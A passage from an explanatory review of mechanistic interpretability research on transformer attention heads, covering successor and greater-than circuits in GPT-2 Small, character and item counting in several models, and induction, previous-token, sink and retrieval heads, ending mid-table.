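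But they read the stream only after each MLP. In GPT-2, a layer's heads write to the stream before its MLP runs, so head 9.1 writes between the readings after MLP 8 and MLP 9. The change between those readings could come from head 9.1, MLP 9 or both. A change in the leading token also doesn't show where the model first computed the successor. In "May June July August", "September" was already second after MLP 8, so a small change from any component could have put it first. MLP 9 might even do this by lowering the score of "August".

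The ablation is similarly ambiguous, because removing MLP 9 would hurt performance whether it computes the successor or strengthens one that the head has already written. Lan and colleagues also ran their sequence prompts on the circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. That circuit includes all 12 MLPs but none of heads 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, and its logit difference was negative for all three kinds of sequence. MLP 9 therefore depends on having the right heads before it, though they may only supply the last member of the sequence.

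Haskins and Adams also credit MLPs 9 and 10 with computing the next numeral, partly because the correct prediction emerges in those layers. An MLP's apparent role can depend heavily on the procedure, however. They report that ablating MLP 8 slightly increases the logit difference for numerals, by 0.146, whereas Lan and colleagues found that removing it from the full model reduces the logit difference by 25 per cent.

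Months give the best reason to think that head 9.1 doesn't continue sequences by itself. When it attends to "August", the three tokens with the highest logits are "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth", none of which is a month. Gould and colleagues' score doesn't count this kind of confusion between sequences. Yet removing the head reduces the logit difference on months by 44 per cent. The head may still give "September" a slightly higher logit than "August", or a later component may convert the position in the sequence into a month. Number words also suggest that the model can find the right position and the right word in separate steps. Given "six seven eight nine", the top token is "10" after MLP 9 and becomes "ten" only after MLP 11.

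Both accounts can therefore be partly right. Head 9.1 could move the place in the sequence forward by one, and MLP 9 could strengthen the result and convert it into the right kind of word. Their relative contributions may also differ between models, since most of Gould and colleagues' detailed evidence comes from Pythia-1.4B. Feucht and colleagues found that an MLP does the arithmetic for "six months after August" in Llama-3.1-8B. They could change the starting month in the residual stream with more than 95 per cent success just before MLP 18, but the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. This result may not apply to lists of months, because GPT-2 can continue those lists even though Engels and colleagues found that it fails at such additions.

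One could start to settle the question for GPT-2 Small by reading the residual stream between head 9.1 and MLP 9. If the successor already ranks first there, MLP 9 isn't needed to put it first. A swap would then show what MLP 9 does with the head's output. In a prompt whose last number is 5, the experimenter would replace head 9.1's output with what it writes for 7, but only in the input to MLP 9, and only after removing the part of the replacement that represents 7 itself. Otherwise an MLP that incremented 7 would also produce 8. If MLP 9 then raises the logit of "8", it is passing on the successor that the head wrote. If it raises the logit of "6", it is computing the successor from information that other heads brought to the last position. The same swap with months would show whether MLP 9 turns "ninth" into "September".

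## Heads that compare numbers or keep count

Besides continuing a sequence, a model may have to determine which of two numbers is larger or count how many items have appeared. These tasks need different computations.

| Ability | Prompt | Correct continuation | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | "Monday Tuesday" | "Wednesday" | The member after the latest one |
| Comparison | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Anything from "33" to "99" | Which two-digit numbers exceed 32 |
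| Counting | "Seoul scored 86. Beijing scored 82. Number of cities:" | "2" | How many records the text contains |

A successor head that attended to "32" would make "33" more likely, but that is only one of 67 valid answers to the second prompt. It wouldn't help with the third prompt, where the answer doesn't follow from any single token.

Counting is difficult for an attention head because its attention weights add up to 1. If a head divides its attention evenly among $N$ identical items, each with value vector $v$, its output is $N \cdot \frac{1}{N} v = v$, whatever $N$ is. The output can depend on $N$ if the head also attends to a fixed position. For example, if each item gets half as much weight as the fixed position, the items' total share is $0.5N/(0.5N+1)$, which is one third for one item and two thirds for four. The share barely changes between 20 items and 21, so a single head like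 this would count large numbers poorly.

### Comparing years in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied comparison with prompts like the one about the war. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model only has to supply the last two digits of a later year. If $Y$ stands for the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ for the probability of answer $y$, their measure of success is

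$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y .$$

GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 prompts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model's probabilities rise abruptly just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because it has learned how long wars and pilgrimages usually last.

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second set of prompts in which the start year ends in 01. A component that normally raises years after 32 will then raise years after 01, many of which are wrong. They started with the components that affect the logits directly and worked backwards:

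1. MLPs 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects, along with head 9.1.
2. These MLPs can't read "32" from the end of the prompt, so the search turned to the heads that supply them. MLP 9 relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

From the last position, the heads attend to "32". When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding, the token with the highest score was usually the start year. The heads therefore seem to carry the year to the end of the prompt without comparing it to anything. The same calculation shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the start year and lower the others, while MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs, since patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14 per cent and patching its indirect paths reduced it by 39 per cent.

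No single neuron in MLP 10 makes the comparison. Each neuron raises or lowers the logits of a fixed set of output years, and the start year changes only the strength of the effect. One neuron might raise the logits of years after 50 and another might lower those of years before 30, each for a different range of start years. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of the cutoff.

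Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit by running everything outside it on the prompts ending in 01. The score fell only from 81.7 to 72.7 per cent, which they report as keeping 89.5 per cent of the original performance. When they instead ran the circuit on those prompts and everything else on the original ones, the score was −36.6 per cent, meaning the model favoured years that were too early. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for this task, and GPT-2 Small can't do the task without it.

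Head 9.1 is also GPT-2 Small's successor head. Raising the logit for "33" after attending to "32" would help in this task, since 33 is the earliest valid answer. Successor heads' bias towards larger values would help too. Hanna and colleagues do not report whether head 9.1 increments the year or only copies it. Comparing the logits it writes for "32" and "33" on their prompts would distinguish the two.

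#### What the circuit cannot compare

The circuit also works on some other prompts. Keeping only the circuit preserved 98.8 per cent of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9 per cent on a prompt about a price range. On a list of rising years it preserved 67.8 per cent, or 90.3 per cent once Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit.

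Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small still uses its "greater-than" circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats "32" and uses different components. The circuit's name therefore describes what it does in familiar kinds of sentences, and does not mean that GPT-2 Small can compare numbers in general.

Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the MLPs use the order of the years or have memorised which years follow each start year. The vectors that reach the MLPs are ordered by start year. However, removing the directions that encode this order made little difference, and removing all the year information that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7 per cent.

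### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents in a model's training data have lines of limited width. To predict a line break in such text, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line, infer the maximum width, and determine whether the next word will fit. Tokens are not labelled with their lengths, so the model has to learn to do all of this. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

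#### Counts on a curve

They averaged the model's layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same number of characters since the last line break, which gave 150 average vectors. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among these vectors, and within those dimensions the vectors lie in order of character count along a twisting curve. The curve resembles the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for number tokens such as "42", except that it represents the character count even at ordinary words such as "called".

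A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. Giving each of the 150 counts its own direction would use far too many dimensions. A straight line would use only one, but its points would be either so close together that noise blurred them or so spread out that some vectors were very long.

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues edited it. In a prompt with 42 characters on the last line, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions. Removing the curve's dimensions altogether made predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break.

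#### How a boundary head compares two counts

The line break token holds a second count, the width of the line it ends. Some heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, use their QK matrix to compare this width with the current character count.

A circle shows the principle more simply than the real six-dimensional curve. Put count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$, where $\omega$ is a small fixed angle per character. If the QK matrix rotates the count forward by $\omega\varepsilon$ before matching it with the width, the attention score is

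$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. A head with $\varepsilon = 5$ therefore attends most to the previous line break at character 45 of a 50-character line, and at character 75 of an 80-character line. With counts on a straight line this would not work, because the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which just keeps growing as the line gets longer.

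The later version of the paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), reports that in Haiku's residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the boundary head's QK matrix transforms them, the similarity is almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

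Haiku uses several boundary heads to measure the distance left in a line, because a single head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The heads usually come in sets of about three, and their attention peaks at different distances from the end of the line. Their summed outputs give each distance its own point on a second curve. Later parts of the model combine the remaining distance with the length of the likely next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

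#### Where the character count comes from

Heads in the first two layers produce the count, using the previous line break as a fixed reference point. Each head attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output depends on how much attention the line break still gets.

Suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first 8 tokens and stops attending to it after 16. Tokens average about four characters, so the head writes an estimate of about 32 characters when all its attention is on the line break and about 64 when none is. A correction raises or lowers the estimate when the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Real heads are individually imprecise, but they shift their attention away from the line break at different points in the line. Five heads in layer 0 together account for 93 per cent of the variance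 in character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict a mistake Haiku would make. Some of these heads also attend to the string "@@", which separates parts of a file in records of code changes, where a line count may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and Haiku stopped predicting the break. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and those that drew attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers had correctly predicted a failure on prose from the heads' attention patterns on code, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

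#### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the character count in openly released models. A linear probe explained 87 per cent of its variance in Gemma-2-9B, 85 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 36 per cent in GPT-2. The models with high scores also had smooth, ordered curves.

GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 63.8 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech attributes this gap to differences in training text. The signal was strongest in the first two layers in Haiku, but not in any of the other models.

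These probes show that the information is present, but they don't show that the models use it. T-Tech also wrapped all its text at 150 characters, so the number of characters used and the number left always add up to about 150. A probe could be decoding either one. The study did not examine attention heads.

### Counting items in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", scattered through essays on other subjects. They compared answers given immediately with answers given after written reasoning. When answering immediately about passages of 1,000 tokens, the typical model was always right with three records, right 30 per cent of the time with ten, and never right with twenty. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage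 points across the 12 models or pairs of models they tested.

#### Retrieval heads with and without reasoning

Both modes depend on retrieval heads, which attend to relevant passages earlier in the text. For immediate answers, Shan and colleagues looked for heads that attend to all the records at once. If $M$ is the share of a head's attention that goes to records, and $p_j$ is record $j$'s share of that attention, the head's broad retrieval score for $N$ records is

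$$B = \frac{M e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j .$$

The quantity $e^H$ is the effective number of records a head attends to. A head scores 0.8 if it spreads 80 per cent of its attention evenly over ten records, and 0.08 if it puts that 80 per cent on a single record.

When the model writes out its reasoning, it usually lists the records one by one. In this case, the important heads attend to the record the model is about to write, and their targeted retrieval score is the share of their attention that goes to that record.

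Shan and colleagues used one set of prompts to choose the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, then ablated those heads on another set. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated | Effect measured | Qwen, chosen | Qwen, random | Gemma, chosen | Gemma, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Change in the answer, as % of the true count | 54.5 | 4.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
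| Targeted | Rise in failures to list the next record (points) | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Targeted | Rise in wrong final counts (points) | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the chosen heads find records. The last row is weaker evidence, because removing random heads also caused many wrong counts. The heads stayed switched off for the rest of the model's output, so an error anywhere in the list could make the total wrong. The tests of targeted heads also used only ten prompts per model.

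The two models differ in how many heads must be removed before they usually fail. Gemma listed the next record in only one of ten cases after losing one head (the fifth in layer 30, counting heads and layers from one). Qwen still listed it in at least nine of ten cases after losing 64 heads, and in four of ten after losing 128. Shan and colleagues noticed that attention to the next record sometimes increased in Qwen's remaining heads, which may be another case of self-repair.

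#### How the model keeps its place

In a numbered list, the model could write each number by incrementing the last instead of keeping count. To rule this out, Shan and colleagues also studied lists without numbers. They copied the model's internal state from one item to the position of the item before it, as if the model had already listed one more item. The model then skipped an item in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma. When they put an item's own state back as a control, the model skipped an item in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials.

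The copied state indicates which record came last as well as how many have passed, so the model might continue from a particular city without representing a number. The experiment shows that the state guides the next retrieval, but not that it contains a count separate from the identity of the last record.

The models base their final answer on the list they have written. Once the list was complete, erasing the original records from the models' internal states did not change accuracy (97 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Gemma). Erasing the written reasoning reduced accuracy to 1 per cent for Qwen and 15 per cent for Gemma. Written reasoning thus replaces one difficult aggregation over the whole text with a series of lookups and a final count of a short list.

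#### Heads that are only "successor-like"

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers, one with written lists and one without, to count chosen letters in scrambled Shakespeare. They call some heads in the model with lists "successor-like" because these heads attend from each listed letter to the separator just before it. They say they do not assume that these heads increment anything.

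The separator is always one token back, so the attention pattern at these positions is that of a previous-token head. The successor-like heads still matter to the task. When Shan and colleagues removed the output of one of them at the listed letters, final accuracy fell from 95 to 45 per cent. Removing the output of each of three other heads in the same layer left accuracy at 79 to 94 per cent. The successor-like head may pass on information about the latest lookup so that the model can continue from the right place.

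#### Other studies of counting heads

*Counting Circuits* (2026) looks for counting heads in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers copied individual heads' outputs between paired images and measured the change in the logit of the correct number. The change was greater than 0.05 for 43 of the 784 heads. These heads matter for counting dots, but a head could exceed this threshold without doing the counting itself, by helping the model see the dots, keep them apart or write the answer.

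Shan and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Hasani and colleagues, who identify internal counters in language and vision-language models, and by Garcia, who finds that a probe can read the right count from a model that gives the wrong answer.

### Which of these heads have appeared in more than one model

The evidence is broadest for the heads that retrieve items for counting. Shan and colleagues found both broad and targeted retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, models from different developers, using the same scores and similar ablations. Their small transformers also developed broad retrieval heads when trained without lists and targeted ones when trained with them, though the researchers trained only one model each way. These results support weak universality, since the same kinds of head recur but Qwen spreads retrieval over many heads and Gemma concentrates it in a few. The heads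 find the items to be counted, but the study did not identify the circuit that updates the count.

Researchers have found the character-counting representation in several model families, but they have demonstrated the boundary heads and the early counting heads only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* includes diagrams of how features interact in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B on a line-breaking prompt, but no comparable analysis of those models' heads. Hanna and colleagues worked out the greater-than circuit only in GPT-2 Small, and the "successor-like" heads come from a single small transformer trained for the purpose.

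## Recurring heads identified by where they attend

Among the heads named for their attention patterns, researchers have reported five types in many models: heads that attend to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, to the token after that copy, to the first token of the text, or to a distant fact that the model is about to repeat. A five-token text is enough to tell the first four apart. Let S mark the start of the text and let A, B and C be any three tokens. When the model reads the second A in "S A B C A", the heads behave as follows:

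| Type | Attends to | What this contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | C | Records which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token head | The first A | Records that this token has occurred already |
| Induction head | B | Raises the logit of B, which followed A last time |
| First-token head (attention sink) | S | Almost nothing |

The fifth type, the retrieval head, needs a longer text and a question about it.

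### Previous-token and duplicate-token heads

For a text of $n$ tokens, a head's previous-token score is its average attention to the position one back:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}.$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies GPT-2 Small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John, runs this test on sequences of random tokens. Neighbouring tokens in these sequences have no grammatical connection, so a head that scores well must be responding to position. L4H11 and L2H2 scored highest.

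Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a ratio called selectivity, which compares a head's attention to the target position with a baseline for the other positions. The printed formula takes a perfectly even spread of attention as the baseline. That ratio could never exceed the number of tokens, about 256 here, yet some reported values are in the millions, so the baseline must be the attention that the other positions actually received. On that reading, a head with a share $a$ of its attention on one target in a text of $T$ tokens has selectivity

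$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/(T-1)}.$$

With 256 tokens, a head that puts 99 per cent of its attention on the previous token scores about 25,000, and one that puts 99.9 per cent there scores about 255,000. Large differences between very high scores therefore reflect tiny differences in how much attention goes elsewhere.

Xu reports that every model has exactly one extreme previous-token head, such as L6H9 in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters (27,776), L3H2 in Pythia 160M (81,792) and L5H2 in Pythia 410M (23,634). By the calculation above, all three heads put about 99 per cent of their attention on the previous token. The larger models fit the claim less well. OLMo 1B has one head far ahead of the rest, but Pythia 1B has two heads above a million, and the top three in OLMoE are between about 2,000 and 5,200. Each of these models also has eight or nine heads above 100. All six models have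 strong previous-token heads, but not all of them have exactly one extreme head.

A head's duplicate-token score is its average attention from a repeated token to the earlier copy. Detecting repetition helps with the sentence about Mary and John, because the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. In GPT-2 Small, L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 were originally labeled as duplicate-token heads. L0H1 is also part of the sequence circuit that Lan and colleagues found.

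Duplicate-token heads have less support from surveys than previous-token heads. None of the 30 heads Xu ranked highest in each of the three smaller models belonged to this class. Mistral-7B has a clear example, though. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in that model on text from novels. Excluding attention to sinks, L15H21 gave 29 per cent of its attention to earlier copies of the current token.

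### How an induction head finds the next token

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties that it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat", then "on", then the rest of the sentence in order.

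In "S A B C A", the head has to attend from the second A to B, although B need not resemble A in any way. K-composition with an earlier previous-token head makes this possible. The circuit works like this:

1. At the position of B, the previous-token head attends to A and writes $W_{OV}^{p}\,x_A$ into the residual stream. The stream there becomes $x_B + W_{OV}^{p}\,x_A$, which amounts to "B, preceded by A".
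2. The same head adds the preceding token at the other positions, so C's position records B, and the first A's position records S.
3. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from $x_A$ and compares it with the key at every position $j$. Its attention score before the softmax is

$$x_A^{\top} W_{QK}\left(x_j + W_{OV}^{p}\,x_{j-1}\right) = x_A^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j + x_A^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{p}\,x_{j-1}.$$

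4. The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If $W_{QK}W_{OV}^{p}$ gives a high value whenever those two tokens are the same, B gets the highest score.
5. The induction head's OV matrix copies the attended token, which raises the logit of B.

Suppose a match adds 5 to the score and everything else adds 0. With five positions, B gets $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97 per cent of the attention. If the match came from the first term instead, the head would attend to the first A, making it a duplicate-token head. The two types differ in which part of the key they match.

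The circuit only checks whether two tokens are the same, so it works for pairs that never occurred in the training data. It also needs two layers, because in a one-layer model the key at B contains nothing about A. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) supports the role given to the previous-token head. The researchers took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The score is still low, and the inserted output contained more than previous-token information, but the increase suggests that some heads can use such information before any training. In trained models, Xu found that removing the strongest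 previous-token heads almost eliminated correct completions of "A B … A".

#### What induction heads are for

Models usually predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning and measure it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They propose that induction heads produce most of it. To do so, the heads would have to go beyond exact repetition and predict B after A when the earlier text contains only something similar to A followed by something similar to B.

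"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson et al. call this strong causal evidence. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is correlational. Part of that evidence is that the heads appear abruptly early in training, just as in-context learning improves. The same change in training could have produced both, so the claim about large models is much less secure than the account of how the two-head circuit copies a token.

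### The repeated-token test

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) gives a simple version of the prefix-matching test:

1. Draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the most common and least common 4 per cent of the vocabulary.
2. Repeat the sequence four times, which gives 200 tokens.
3. From each token in the last three repeats, add up the head's attention to the tokens that directly followed earlier copies of it.
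4. Average over those 150 tokens, then over five different random sequences.

If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the score for one sequence is

$$\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=51}^{200}\ \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ t_{j-1}=t_i}} A_{ij}.$$

A head that always attends to the right places scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.016. In Llama-3-8B, about 3 per cent of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The test can also use tokens that are not words. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, using random speech tokens, random text tokens and mixtures of the two.

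This score does not measure whether the head copies the token it attends to, which is the second half of the definition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) adds a copying score based on eigenvalues, which also equals 1 for an ideal induction head. *Interpretability in the Wild* checks copying on the repeated text by measuring how far each head's output points towards the correct next token. In GPT-2 Small, L5H5 and L6H9 were among both the five heads with the highest induction scores and the 20 that contributed most to the next token. Most of the name movers and their backups also wrote in the direction of the next token, so a head can help continue repeated text without being an induction head.

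### Matching longer contexts and meaning

Matching a single token doesn't determine where the head should attend if different tokens have followed it earlier in the text. For example, if a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the head has two places to attend at the next "San". A longer match can help distinguish between them. If the current text reads "moved to San" and an earlier passage reads "moved to San Antonio", three tokens match instead of one, which favors "Antonio".

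Oskin tested whether heads in Mistral-7B attend more strongly to a possible induction target after a longer match, comparing the attention the target receives with the head's average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, targets received 1.7 times the average after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. The effect was far larger in L18H0, which gave 21 times its average attention after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match. Of the 107 heads that responded clearly to one-token matches, 101 responded at least one and a half times as strongly to longer ones.

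#### Heads that adapt to nested patterns

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested harder patterns. They arranged the same few tokens into chunks with different fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and built long sequences by repeating the chunks in random order. The token after "c" may be "a" or "b", depending on the chunk. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger repeating units.

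Saanum and colleagues first found the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models with the usual repeated-token test, then checked whether each head attended to successors from the right kind of chunk. Some heads in early layers, which they call static, attended to all earlier successors regardless of context. Others in later layers, which they call adaptive, learned over the course of the text which successors to attend to. They report the same results for four models outside the Qwen2.5 family. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

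The adaptive heads need information about which chunk a token belongs to. Using linear probes, the researchers found this information in the outputs of other heads, which they call context-matching heads. One of them, L13H4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, is a previous-token head. After the researchers removed L13H4, the induction head L14H3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. Other heads must therefore have supplied enough information for the one-token match. L13H4 seems to have helped pass along information from further back, which could happen if previous-token heads in successive layers each move it one position forward.

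#### Matching by meaning

Where some heads attend depends on more than a repeated run of words. Saanum and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge, and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". The words just before the last "San" don't match the text before either city's earlier mention. The adaptive head L19H3 still attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head L2H3 attended to both about equally. Tests on 32 prompts showed the same pattern.

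Oskin found similar behavior in novels. In one case, a group of heads helped complete "said the" by attending to "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier. When these heads pointed to the right token and a rule based on the longest word match did not, the passage they attended to usually shared no words with the text just before the current token. Because these cases were selected for the rule's failure, little word overlap is expected. They show that the heads use something besides word matching, but they don't show how often this happens.

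Oskin also describes a 2025 study in which Feucht and colleagues used ablation to separate two routes for copying. The token route repeats text exactly, while the concept route, often called concept induction, carries meaning across paraphrases and translations. For example, a head in the concept route could help a model continue a French passage from its English version, even if the two share no tokens.

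Matching by meaning may work over shorter distances than matching by word. Oskin hid a fact and three similar decoys in a long document. When the question used the fact's key word, Mistral-7B answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time from 32,000 tokens away. When the question described the fact without sharing any content word with it, accuracy was just as high at 1,000 tokens but at most 16 per cent at 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, in every model tested. The experiment measured whole models, so it does not show which heads fail at long range.

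### Heads that park attention on the first token

Many heads attend to the first token when nothing matches. Xu credits the name "attention sink" to Xiao and colleagues (2024), who used the effect to run models on continuous streams of text while storing less about past tokens.

The simplest score is a head's average attention to the first position, which can be measured on any text. Xu calls a head a first-token head if the first token is its most favoured target and its selectivity is at least 30. By that rule, 54 per cent of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78 per cent in OLMo 1B qualify, compared with about 20 per cent in the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Xu found none in the first two layers of any model, at any stage of training examined.

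Oskin defines sinks more broadly, including newlines, the first 64 positions and any other token that receives more than 5 per cent of all the attention in a passage. By this definition, sinks receive about 60 per cent of all attention in Mistral-7B, and 84 per cent in layer 2. The median head, however, puts at least 90 per cent of its attention on sinks for only 3.8 per cent of tokens.

Sink tokens have unusually long vectors. In layer 2, the start token's vector is 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's is 712 times as long. To test whether heads depend on sinks, Oskin spread a head's attention to sinks over the last 64 tokens instead. In the layers tested, this harmed the model more than switching the head off. Attending to a sink therefore has much the same effect as switching the head off, while moving that attention to ordinary tokens adds noise.

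### Retrieval heads in long texts

Wu and colleagues (2024) identified retrieval heads with a test that hides a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, restate the method and extend it. At each step of the answer, a head scores a hit if the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model writes. With a needle of $N$ tokens, the score is

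$$\frac{\text{number of hits}}{N},$$

averaged over 600 combinations of needle, text length and position. If a head attends most to "Francisco" in a ten-token needle while the model writes "Francisco", it gains 0.1.

A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.01. With ten-token needles, a head could reach that score with one hit in every ten tests. Patel and colleagues tested five languages and found that 203 of 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 212 of 1,024 in Phi3.5-3B and 183 of 1,024 in Llama3.1-8B qualified in at least one. In each model, between 42 and 58 per cent of these retrieval heads qualified in all five languages. Phi3.5-3B had the largest share of retrieval heads that qualified in only one language, mostly English.

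Induction heads can also score hits on the needle test. Once the model has written "San", an induction head attends to the "Francisco" that follows "San" in the needle. Retrieval heads that are not induction heads can be distinguished only at the start of the answer, where there may be no earlier word to match, or in answers that do not repeat the needle word for word. Oskin found the same overlap. Of 16 heads in Mistral-7B chosen for reading useful earlier passages, 13 were selected whichever half of the novels was used. Oskin identifies them with Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads, and all 13 attended more strongly after longer word matches, as induction heads do.

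#### Retrieval across languages

Patel and colleagues then wrote the needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. Retrieval-transition heads are those that attend to the source word while the model writes its translation. A language model matched the corresponding words, and its precision against human judgments was 0.67 for Chinese, so the scores contain some noise.

In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for English were also among the top 15 retrieval heads. To compare the importance of the two types, Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads of each type and tested the models on MMLU-ProX, a set of reasoning questions in many languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in five languages.

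| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 29.3 |
| Random | 36.1 | 25.5 |
| Retrieval | 28.8 | 12.1 |
| Retrieval-transition | 17.9 | 8.6 |

The questions and answers were in the same language, so the retrieval-transition heads must do more than translate. They may help turn the model's internal representation of a concept into words. The pattern did not hold for Llama3.1-8B in Chinese, where masking ordinary retrieval heads did more damage. The random heads are also a weak control. Most of the leading retrieval-transition heads in Qwen2.5-7B are in the middle layers, so masking random heads from those layers would show how much of the damage depends on the particular heads.

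### How common each type is

Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B covers 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. It leaves out attention to sinks and groups the remaining attention by target.

| Where the attention goes | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Current token | 7.2 |
| Previous token | 8.1 |
| 2 to 64 tokens back | 37.2 |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4 |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3 |
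| Token after the last copy of the current token | 1.7 |
| The same, but matching a mid-layer vector instead of the token | 1.7 |
| Earlier copy of the current token | 1.5 |
| Token before that copy | 1.0 |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8 |

Since sinks take about 60 per cent of all attention, the previous token receives only about 3 per cent of the total and standard induction targets about 0.7 per cent. These are averages, and some heads are specialised. L18H0, for example, gives 51 per cent of its non-sink attention to induction targets. The averages also depend on the text, because novels repeat themselves less than text such as computer code. Even a small share of attention can matter a great deal when the text repeats.

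Most heads divide their attention among several targets. The previous token is the leading target for 214 of the 1,024 heads, but the median head gives its leading target only 23 per cent of its non-sink attention. Oskin classifies one head as nearly pure. Calling all 214 "previous-token heads" would therefore describe most of them badly.

Xu's survey compares models but covers only their most specialised heads. It ranks heads by how much their outputs vary across texts, summed over training. It then assigns each head to the target for which its selectivity is highest, or to no class if that selectivity is below 30. The table shows the results for the 30 top-ranked heads in each model.

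| Class | GPT-2-style, 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
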